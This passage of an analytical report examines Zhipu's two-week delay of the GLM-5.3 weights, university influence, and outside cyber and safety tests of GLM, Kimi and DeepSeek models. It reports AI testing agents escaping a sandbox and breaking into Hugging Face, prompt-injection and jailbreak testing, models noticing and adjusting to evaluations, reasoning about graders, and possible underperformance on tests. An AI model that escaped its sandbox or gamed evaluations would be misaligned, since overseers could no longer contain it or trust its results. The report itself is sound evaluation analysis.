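Zhipu could also have learned about the danger without Tsinghua. Compared with Tsinghua, Clouditera submitted four times as many findings and the Nankai laboratory about two-thirds as many. The laboratory has no known stake in Zhipu or seat on its board. Zhipu's own benchmark results showed the same danger in a more convenient form. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made one of those benchmarks, CyberGym. If an academic tool helped persuade Zhipu to wait, there is better evidence that it came from Berkeley than from Tsinghua.

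The number of verified vulnerabilities could be much lower than Zhipu's headline total of 2,436. ChinaTechNews calls the vulnerabilities "verified", but 吕 says only that the teams had screened them and removed duplicates. In the original CyberGym study, as noze points out, a search for new bugs produced 759 crashes. Only 35 of them still affected the latest versions of the software, and people confirmed nine previously unknown flaws by hand. Zhipu's vulnerabilities had already passed a first screening, so the same ratio would give far too low an estimate. But outsiders could check few of them, because the register had disclosed details of only 53 by 18 August.

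### The weights and the missing test results

Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights on the evening of 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

The company did not publish what the evaluation found. Its model card has results for coding, office work and hacking, but none for refusals, resistance to manipulation or any other safety test, including Tsinghua's SafetyBench, which Zhipu had used for earlier models. The card also does not describe a new safeguard or name a tester. Readers cannot tell who approved the release or what result would have stopped it.

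The hacking scores on the card match those Zhipu announced at the launch. One footnote dates another result to 14 August, so the company probably copied the table without retesting the final version. Zhipu may have trained the model during the two weeks to refuse dangerous requests more often, which would not necessarily lower its score on a test that permits hacking. But nothing published shows that the model people downloaded was any safer than the one Zhipu launched.

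The fixed date is another reason for caution. Zhipu announced a two-week wait before it had finished the tests, then released the weights on schedule. The tests may have gone well, but a company that wanted the results to determine the release could have said what it was looking for and left the date open.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but changed the licence for GLM-5.3. Anyone may still run or modify the model and sell products based on it, but an organisation with annual turnover above $10 billion must undergo a security review before offering the model as a service. This requirement affects the largest cloud companies, which compete with Zhipu to host its models, but does nothing to stop criminal gangs, which have no reason to follow the licence.

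Hardware is a more practical obstacle. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. But a well-funded attacker can rent suitable machines, and noze mentions software that runs the equally large GLM-5.2 in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk, though this is slower.

The card does show that Tsinghua's safety researchers were still close to Zhipu in 2026. In it, Zhipu asks users to cite the technical report on GLM-5, whose listed authors include Huang Minlie and Wang Hongning, who both worked on Tsinghua's test of agent safety. The card includes eight tests of coding, three of hacking and several of agents at work, but not the Tsinghua test.

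The similar wait before Zhipu opened the GLM-5.4 API in November makes the August delay look less like a one-off gesture.

### Kimi K3 and the limits that came later

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and published the weights on the date it had promised. K3's users also had to wait for the weights after the launch, but Moonshot is not known to have given safety as the reason or to have offered security partners early access. American and British government institutes tested the model in July, though neither is known to have had a say in its release.

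Zhipu and Moonshot may have made different decisions because their models differed in hacking ability. In Zhipu's model card, K3 scored slightly higher on hacking than GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had released in June without a safety delay, and well below GLM-5.3 on exploitation. If both companies had followed the same rule, such as "wait if the model gets more than 50% on ExploitBench", Zhipu would have delayed GLM-5.3 and Moonshot would have released K3 on time. Neither company is known to have such a rule, but they could have acted differently without having different attitudes to safety.

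Moonshot acted on cyber misuse in October by removing cybersecurity data from parts of K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's success rate on the company's own hacking test by 9.5 points, to 81%.

Removing data is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because someone who wants the missing knowledge has to find suitable data and train the model on it. But the October measure could not affect the original K3, whose weights were already public. An attacker can keep using that model to avoid the newer one's limits.

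| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 28 August, two weeks after launch | On the promised date |
| Safety reason for the wait | Unexpected hacking ability | None known |
| Special access for security partners | Yes | None known |
| Published effect of safeguards | None | None for K3, but a fall of 9.5 points for K3.1 Pro |
| Who approved the release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
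| University role | Tsinghua and Nankai used GLM models to find bugs | None known |

Zhipu, the company with a professor as chief scientist, was more visibly careful about when it released its weights. Moonshot, which has no such formal tie, published better evidence that it had made a model less dangerous. Two releases are not enough to show which company takes more care overall, especially as the models differed in hacking ability and came out several weeks apart. But they show that a Chinese developer can delay open weights for a stated safety reason and remain at the frontier, and that a Chinese developer can measure a safeguard without any known academic help.

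Comparing Zhipu's two decisions is more useful than comparing Zhipu with Moonshot. Zhipu already had formal ties to Tsinghua in June, when it released GLM-5.2 without a safety delay. Two months later, it delayed GLM-5.3. The ties alone can't explain the change because they were the same both times. They might have mattered in combination with the new test results, for instance if an academic adviser saw no problem in June but objected in August. Showing this would require a record of the objection.

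### Why Zhipu waited

Zhipu's explanation is that the model had become too good at hacking to release without further checks. This fits both the scores and the timing, but doesn't explain why the company cared or why it chose this response.

Tang's convictions are one possible explanation for the delay. In July he had asked for constraints that keep pace with capability, and a delay after an unexpected jump in capability is a natural way to apply that idea. He also had enough authority to insist on one. But nobody has reported who proposed the delay, and a chief scientist's general support for safety is compatible with almost any release plan.

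American companies had already released models in stages. Baptista and Chen note that Zhipu's promise to expand access "through a consistent and responsible process" echoes the language of Project Glasswing, the scheme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model. Zhipu also measured its model's hacking ability against OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores. The resemblance is the best public evidence of where Zhipu got the form of its decision, and it suggests the source was a competitor. Zhipu's approach was less strict, though. DeepLearning.AI contrasts its temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

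Foreign criticism probably added some pressure. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. Graphistry's researchers also suggested that Zhipu might have trained it illegally on the output of American models. Zhipu did not respond to Axios, but it would have known that its next model would face closer scrutiny. The best-known criticism, from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came too late to affect the decision. On 17 August, three days after Zhipu had announced the delay, he warned that open models with such skills would probably make cyberattacks much worse.

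While GLM-5.2 was still Zhipu's latest model, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models. The Commerce Ministry's talks with developers about overseas access gave Zhipu a motive to show that it could manage the risks itself. But Zhipu published GLM-5.3 worldwide after a two-week wait, so the delay was probably not an official attempt to keep the model from foreign users. An article in the capital's official newspaper 北京日报, *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026), presented the model's hacking ability as a local breakthrough and did not mention the delay.

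The delay also had some commercial benefit. For two weeks, anyone who wanted the flagship had to use Zhipu's service, because no other company could host it. Warning that a model is too powerful for immediate release is also good advertising. Yet Zhipu's shares fell by 3.6% on launch day, and customers who can't send private code to an outside server had to wait. The money at stake in two weeks was probably small either way, which may be why the company was able to be cautious.

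University advice is the least supported of these explanations. The evidence for it is Tsinghua's part in the bug hunt and the presence of academics around the company, and no document or witness connects either to the delay. Zhipu most likely delayed because of its own test results, Anthropic's example, and an expectation that critics in Washington and perhaps Beijing would be watching. Tang may well have pushed for the delay, but if he did, he acted as a manager, unless something from his university work had persuaded him.

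### Tang's case for openness

Zhipu's decision not to keep GLM-5.3 closed for good is consistent with a position the company and its founder had taken all year. When it released GLM-5.2 in June, shortly after a sudden restriction on some American frontier models, Zhipu called for AGI to be a foundation for everyone and objected to access that a few rules could revoke at any moment. *GLM 5.2 Is Out* (2026), a repost, preserves the statement.

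Tang made the argument about safety more directly in an internal memo that Bloomberg saw. As The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* summarises it, he wrote that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. This is a familiar argument from open-source software, that if thousands of people can examine a system, they should find its faults sooner than a small team working in private.

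An incident that summer supported his view. OpenAI's testing agents escaped from an ExploitGym environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but their safeguards blocked the request. It used GLM-5.2 instead, an open model that would answer detailed questions about hacking and that it could run on its own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere.

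The objection is that a developer cannot recall published weights, correct them or switch them off. Zhipu accepted at least part of this in its launch post on X, where it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were out. The trusted access programme could therefore restrict who used the model for only two weeks. After that, a user whom Zhipu had refused could download the model and train away any remaining safeguards.

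The analogy with software also fails when a fault needs fixing. When volunteers find a bug in an open program, its maintainers issue a corrected version and most users install it. If researchers find that a model helps with attacks, the developer can release a safer successor, but attackers will keep the old one, and nobody can fix their copies.

A delay can still help if defenders use it to repair the software that the model would let others attack. Zhipu offered to scan open-source projects for free, and the finders sent their results to China's national vulnerability databases so that repairs could begin. But two weeks is a short time for repairs. On 18 August, 2,383 of the 2,436 findings were still under embargo, which usually means that repairs are unfinished. Ten days later, anyone with enough computing power could run the same kind of model over the same code. Some of those flaws must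 already have been within reach of GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, but the new release gave attackers a tool that was far better at exploiting flaws.

Tsinghua's security researchers could have given Zhipu useful advice on this question. The NASP laboratory had submitted 325 of the findings and would have had a good idea of how long repairs take. A recommendation to wait until, for example, most of the critical flaws had patches would have tied the release to a measurable reduction in risk. Zhipu has not mentioned receiving such a recommendation.

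By November Tang was talking publicly about a different danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces them. The DIGITIMES journalist Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang described it as both a critical path to AGI and a source of new risks to human oversight. Tang has a direct interest in both claims, because self-training was one of the four priorities in his July letter to staff and one of the main purposes of the money Zhipu raised in September. In the letter, he told staff that models which write their own code and produce their own training data would outpace human engineers.

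Openness protects less against this risk than against software flaws, because outsiders can examine a model only after its developer publishes it, and a system that improves itself could change many times inside the company before then. Interpretability research might help if Zhipu does what Tang promised and uses the results to decide when to stop. GLM-5.3 showed a small version of this problem. Zhipu's automated training environments rewarded one skill, a more dangerous one improved along with it, and the company later wrote that this had happened faster than it expected.

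## Outside safety tests of Zhipu and Moonshot models

Zhipu did not publish the results of its two weeks of checks on GLM-5.3, so the public must rely on outside testers to learn how safely its models behave. Government institutes in the United States, Britain and China have tested GLM models, as have several private groups, and some of these testers also tested Moonshot's Kimi. Their results make it possible to compare Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, the last of which has no founding tie to a university. If such ties make developers more careful, Zhipu's models should behave most safely and DeepSeek's least safely.

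### What the comparison would need to show

Three developers can be ranked in six orders, so the predicted order would occur by chance about one time in six even if universities had no effect. A stronger design would follow one developer over time. If GLM became safer just after Zhipu adopted a Tsinghua training method, and rival models from the same months did not, chance and industry-wide progress would be much less likely explanations.

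Models also differ for reasons unrelated to university researchers. A developer that releases later can copy safeguards that others have tried. A more capable model may be better at recognising a dangerous request, and is better at carrying one out. Firms that sell agents to businesses have commercial reasons to protect them from tampering. Any of these factors could produce a gap between GLM and Kimi that looks like university influence. Regulators, meanwhile, push all Chinese developers towards similar behaviour on political subjects.

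### Capability and safeguards

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do when it tries, such as breaking into a computer. Safeguards are whatever stops it from doing that for the wrong person, including training to refuse and filters that check requests and answers. Suppose a model succeeds at a proportion $c$ of the dangerous tasks it attempts and refuses a proportion $r$ of those it receives. If it is no more likely to refuse hard tasks than easy ones, the proportion it completes is

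$$H = c\,(1-r)$$

A weak model that refuses no harmful tasks and succeeds at 20% of those it attempts would complete 20 in 100. A stronger model that refuses half and succeeds at 60% of the rest would complete 30, even though its developer did more to prevent harm.

Open weights widen the gap, because users can train the model not to refuse. When $r$ is zero, the strong model completes 60 tasks and the weak one completes 20. Capability scores are therefore the better guide to what a determined attacker could do with GLM or Kimi, while refusals show more about how much care the developer took. Capability scores also partly reflect that care, since a developer can reduce the capability itself, as Moonshot did when it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training.

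### How well the models attack computers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when Zhipu released it on 16 June. It was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

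CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam marking, to put many models and tests on one scale. The method assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and uses the gap between them to calculate the model's chance of success. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI also uses the method to estimate missing results. From a subset of problems, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, against 39.3% for GLM-5.2.

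Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) joined CAISI to test Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later and relied on a smaller set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. On the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, which agrees with the scores Zhipu later published beside GLM-5.3's. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

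The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a real company with decent security would be harder to attack.

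K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is probably real, since it appears on both tests. Smaller gaps are less reliable because a model's score can change between assessments. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own version of ExploitBench earlier in July, the model scored 21.4%, nearly three points lower than in the joint assessment.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro was weaker at hacking than GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before its release, while V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. On the simulated network, V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. But one run on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro 38 times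 for the price of one GLM-5.2 run.

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 did best on short technical tasks. It also solved three tasks that required several steps of exploitation and a change of plan when the first approach failed.

These results mostly show which developer had built the stronger model by the summer of 2026, so they do not establish that DeepSeek was the safest developer and Moonshot the least safe.

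Outside tests may still have influenced Zhipu. In July, CAISI noted that Zhipu had reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. In August, Zhipu published three sets of them for GLM-5.3, including ExploitBench. The new model's unexpected hacking skill was reason enough to publish them, but Zhipu would also have known that foreign governments were going to measure that skill. ExploitBench comes from Carnegie Mellon University, so any academic credit for the change would go to a university outside China, as with Berkeley's CyberGym.

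### What the models refuse

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards separately from its abilities and ran the same kind of tests on Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4. It first asked for help with 30 plainly malicious cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, with or without a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 behaved very differently as an agent. CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, each allowing up to 300 turns, and it refused none of them. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none in ten about 6% of the time. However, the French nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (research that can serve both medicine and weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight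 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish testing it.

Kimi K3 was no better on exploit development, where its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI set. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, mainly those involving reverse engineering, but not often enough to hold up the testing. AISI gave the two models different tasks, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek took more care. Still, the result fits poorly with the expectation that the developer with no founding tie to a university would have the weakest safeguards.

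Zhipu's results were better on biology. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, though still much more often than the American ones. The test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is right, so a model that gives detailed but wrong answers would score as badly as one that gives working instructions.

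Part of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from how CAISI tested them. It tested the American models as the public gets them, including any extra filters the developer had added, but tested the Chinese models with only the safeguards trained into them, because someone who downloads the weights gets nothing more. The comparison is fair for judging the risk from downloaded models, but it may understate how careful Zhipu is with its own service. Comparisons among the Chinese models are not affected, because all of them ran without extra filters.

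Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tried to see how much the hosting service affects K3's test results. He tested the model on Moonshot's service with a filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and on another company's machines with both switched off. The comparison is sensible, but he changed the filter and the reasoning together, so either could explain a difference between the two versions.

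### Resistance to hijacked instructions

An agent that reads email or documents can come across instructions that an attacker planted there. If the agent follows them, the attacker has hijacked it. This danger differs from a user asking for something harmful, because here the user is the victim.

CAISI built a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to test whether models would follow them. The attacks had four different goals. For each combination, CAISI used a separate set of trials to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, so that the final test was fair. None of the selected attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran software that repeatedly generated new attacks tailored to each model. It took more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open models, but fewer than against the American closed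 models. This second test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one attacker goal and one way of planting the instructions.

The hijacking and biology results are the best evidence that Zhipu releases safer models than Moonshot and DeepSeek. Neither capability nor release date explains the gap with DeepSeek very well. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 90.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 43.8% on a private programming test, while Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and 41.7%. V4 Pro came out in April and GLM-5.2 in June.

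Zhipu's products partly explain the improvement. Customers would soon abandon an agent that obeyed instructions in any stranger's email, so Zhipu has a strong reason to work on preventing hijacking whether or not university researchers are involved. Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua could have helped, but Zhipu reported no hijacking results of its own for GLM-5.2 and credited nobody with the improvement.

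The biology result is more interesting because it is harder to explain commercially. It would look roughly the same whether a Tsinghua adviser had pressed Zhipu for more refusals in biology or a Zhipu engineer had read Anthropic's safety policy and copied parts of it.

### Loss of control

The tests above cover misuse and outside attacks. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation whose surveys count safety papers, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that also covers loss of control. Most developers' results for the third quarter of 2025 were poor. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that 40% of models scored above 80 on a test of resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families, both American, stayed above 80 throughout. On an honesty test, four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Concordia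 uses honesty scores as an early warning of loss of control, since a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or what it is about to do.

By May 2026, Concordia AI had found in its first-quarter report that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold.

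Better safeguards and higher risk can go together. Using the earlier formula, suppose models go from completing 10% of the dangerous tasks they attempt to completing 40%, while their refusal rate improves from 50% to 60%. The share of dangerous tasks they complete rises from 5% to 16%, more than three times as much, although every developer has become more careful. (Concordia also launched a second version of its platform in July, so changes in the tests may account for some of the rise.)

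These are industry-wide trends and do not rank Zhipu against Moonshot. Misuse safeguards improved across developers with very different histories, so a tie to Tsinghua can't have been necessary for that improvement. Companies seem to need more help with loss of control, and academics would have more room to make a difference there.

Testing for it is difficult because models may notice the test. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, put models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often they recognised the test and adjusted their behaviour. Constantin reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so 60% of the time, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at nearly 80%. Neo attributed DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning, so the ranking may reflect capability more than how each developer trained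 its model.

K3 seems to have the same tendency as K2.6. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that K3 referred to the test set-up in about 61% of 2,544 runs, more than twice the rate of Claude Sonnet 5. K3 sometimes reasoned about an automatic grader that did not exist. This figure can't be compared directly with Neo's, because a model can mention a test without behaving differently because of it.

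A good score on a loss-of-control test is therefore less trustworthy for Kimi than for GLM. This is less of a problem for hacking tests, because a model might underperform on purpose but can't break into a simulated network without the skill to do so. The institutes' capability scores may be too low, but not too high.

Anthropic (2026) ran a wider set of simulations that summer to look for agents that work against the people they serve. The simulations included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 but no GLM model, so they can't be used to compare Zhipu with Moonshot.

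### The Chinese state's own tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models with the help of an industry alliance. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models, including nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu, two from DeepSeek and none from Moonshot. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that one model had controllable risk, three had low risk, nine had medium risk and two had high risk.

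CAICT did not say which model got which result. Zhipu's four models could be the four safest or include both high-risk ones. Even if CAICT had named the models, a clean record for Zhipu would have been weak evidence of extra care, because Zhipu would have avoided both high-risk labels about 52% of the time if they had been assigned at random.

CAICT's more alarming findings have the same problem. It reported that attacks had raised the rate of harmful output by 200% in one Chinese reasoning model, which it did not identify. The rate therefore tripled, but that could be a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

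In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its first results of the year covered agents that run on phones and other devices. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, these agents seldom produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. American testers had found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused openly malicious questions but carried out exploit tasks as an agent. Since government testers in both countries found this pattern, Chinese developers in general have probably worked harder to prevent harmful text than harmful actions.

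CAICT's main 2026 tests, scheduled for June and July, cover only some of the areas in the new benchmark. Companies register to take part, and participants receive certificates. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so the models included may well be safer than those left out.

### Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek side by side

| Test | Zhipu | Moonshot | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
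| Capability: turning browser flaws into attacks | GLM-5.2: 24% | K3: 32% | No comparable figure |
| Capability: average progress in a 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2: step 11 | K3: step 17 | V4-Pro: behind GLM-5.2 |
| Safeguards: refusing to develop attacks | GLM-5.2: no refusals in ten tasks | K3: safeguards did not prevent attempts | V4-Pro: occasional refusals, on different tasks |
| Safeguards: sensitive biology questions | GLM-5.2: answered least often of the three | K2.6: answered more often | V4: answered more often |
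| Safeguards: resisting hijacked instructions | GLM-5.2: probably the most robust of the three | K2.6: probably less robust | V4: probably less robust |
| Noticing a test and adjusting to it | GLM-5.1: 39% | K2.6: 60% | V4 Pro: 17% |

Zhipu does somewhat better than Moonshot on safeguards, but the two rows of the table that favour it compare GLM-5.2 with K2.6. Moonshot replaced K2.6 with K3 a month after GLM-5.2 came out, and K3 might have closed the gap. Moonshot also does better than DeepSeek in one test outside the table. Neo Research tried a three-year-old jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro but failed on K2.6, as the theory about university ties predicts. But the jailbreak also failed on a model from Alibaba, which began as an online retailer.

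Regulation is the most likely reason for some of the similarities. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The rate in Chinese was about the same for a DeepSeek model, R1-0528. Moonshot's founders went to Tsinghua and DeepSeek's parent company traded shares, but the same officials can block both companies' chatbots. A professor's advice would probably make little difference to this kind of content safety.

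Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to The Next Web. Developers can therefore handle biology differently without breaking the law, and biology is among the areas where GLM-5.2 did better than its Chinese rivals.

### Who ran the tests

Readers in Beijing may reasonably distrust an American government assessment of Zhipu, because the department that houses CAISI also put the company on its export blacklist. But CAISI published several findings in Zhipu's favour, and Britain's institute reached a similar view of GLM-5.2's hacking ability using its own tasks. CAISI also reproduced two of Zhipu's published benchmark results to check that its copy of the model worked properly.

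Outside tests can correct a developer's own account. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. Similarly, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on some tests that DeepSeek's own report had left out. CAISI's hijacking and safeguard tests are also private, so developers cannot easily train for them. But nobody else can rerun these tests, whereas others could rerun SafetyBench.

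The timing of these tests limited what the testers could change. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the weights came out, and published a summary on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). K3 was a partial exception, because the British and American institutes published their first findings on 23 July, after the launch but four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They had found K3 well behind the leading models at hacking, which gave Moonshot little reason to delay the release.

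No account of these tests mentions a Chinese university group that had access to a GLM or Kimi model before its release. Tsinghua has people who could do such work, and some of them have advised Zhipu. If a Tsinghua laboratory had tested GLM-5.2 in May on biology questions like CAISI's, Zhipu would still have had time to retrain the model before anyone could download it.

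## Interviews, company ratings and state rules

Employees of Zhipu and Moonshot would know whether a professor had ever persuaded them to change a model or delay a release. Several foreign visitors interviewed Chinese developers in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded Zhipu's safety practices. Neither the interviews nor the grades show professors changing what the firms do. Academics have a more visible role in the national bodies that advise on AI policy and set standards, but little of what they have said about loss of control over AI has become a legal requirement.

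### What visitors heard from developers

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes July's World AI Conference in Shanghai for the Asia Society, an American policy institute. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules and seldom as a research priority of their own. Developers already find the rules burdensome, and loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several people also told him that American limits on chip exports make safety worse, because a laboratory short of computing power has less to spare for testing and is more likely to cut corners.

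Graylin does not name these people, say how many there were or list their employers. His conclusion could rest on only a few conversations, and it may not hold for Zhipu or Moonshot.

People who say a chip shortage limits safety research also have an interest in getting more chips. Graylin heard requests for removal from American blacklists more often than any other request, and Zhipu is on one of those lists. The argument is still partly right, because training a model to resist attacks uses the same machines as building the next model, and engineers lose more time adapting their software to Chinese chips. But many of the missing tests are cheap, like the simulated network attack that cost about $46 a run with GLM-5.2. A chip shortage might explain why a laboratory does little safety research, but it hardly explains why Zhipu published no refusal rates for GLM-5.3.

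In spring 2026 an American AI researcher visited Zhipu, Moonshot, Tsinghua and three other developers within 36 hours. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he writes that far fewer researchers there than in the United States had developed views on the long-term social risks of AI or wanted to influence them. The Chinese researchers saw their job as building the best model. He partly attributes this to an education system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. A commenter who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that a pure engineering mindset often overwhelms broader questions of politics and morality.

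The same visitor found that many of the main contributors to the models were still students. In principle, this gives universities a good way to influence the firms, since a student could bring a safety idea from the laboratory to the firm within a week. But if most of these students care mainly about building the best model, they are more likely to bring ideas about training than about safety.

Nathan Labenz gives a more mixed picture in *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), an episode of his podcast, Cognitive Revolution, about the two weeks he spent there in July. Senior managers at one large technology company insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and had an AI agent that sent them a daily report on the American debate about AI safety. Start-ups, which were racing to catch up, seemed to do less. Labenz suspects that some of them reason,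 as Meta once did, that releasing a model adds little danger if an equally capable American one has been public for a year without a disaster. That reasoning is weaker for GLM-5.2, which was only months behind the best closed models at hacking.

Labenz's evidence also has limits. He names nobody, and the managers he met included the company's head of communications and its general counsel, whose jobs involve reassuring visitors. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, sponsored the episode. But Labenz paid for the trip himself, and his main argument is that Americans underestimate China's concern about safety.

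Researchers may also say less than they think. The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have said publicly that they are working towards AGI. But in *Mandate of AI*, an essay on China's AI industry, researchers asked about AGI in person kept giving visitors the same modest reply, that they wanted AI to replace them. The essay attributes this to prudence in front of Westerners who might write down the answer. A researcher who shrugs off a question about catastrophic risk may be indifferent, or may not want to discuss it with a foreigner.

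Neither Graylin nor Interconnects reports asking whether academics had influenced a firm's safety work, so the lack of examples in their accounts is only weak evidence against such influence. It would be more useful to interview someone who worked on GLM-5.3 in August and could say who suggested the extra tests.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, three of them Chinese. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities or protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade each company in six areas. The overall score is the average of the six grades, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

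| Area | Main indicators | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (highest overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | Published plans for finding and limiting severe risks | D- | D- | F | B- |
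| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling very capable AI | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, policy positions | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

Zhipu's overall grade fell from a D in the previous edition, and DeepSeek's fell from a D to an F. The experts gave Zhipu some credit for its dedicated safety team, the safety research built into its products and its ability to respond to incidents. But they thought its rating owed more to Chinese regulation than to any leadership of its own. The institute advised Zhipu to stop deferring entirely to the government on highly advanced AI, a strategy it called "complete passivity".

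Alibaba, which has no founding tie to a university, scored within 0.01 of Zhipu, and both scored clearly higher than DeepSeek. A 0.01 gap is about what would result if one of the five experts changed one grade in one of the six areas from D to D+ (0.3 ÷ (5 × 6) = 0.01). These grades therefore give no evidence that Tsinghua's ties to Zhipu make the company more careful.

One objection is that a rating based on public documents penalises companies that disclose little. A firm could test every model for help with biological weapons, tell only the regulator and still get an F. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that Chinese firms may publish fewer voluntary policies because they expect the government to set the rules. To make the comparison fairer, it gave the experts a summary of Chinese regulation, and the panel included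 Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

The institute also sent every company a survey, which gave them a chance to describe unpublished work. Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese developers to answer. Alibaba got almost the same score as Zhipu, so skipping the survey does not seem to have lowered its score much.

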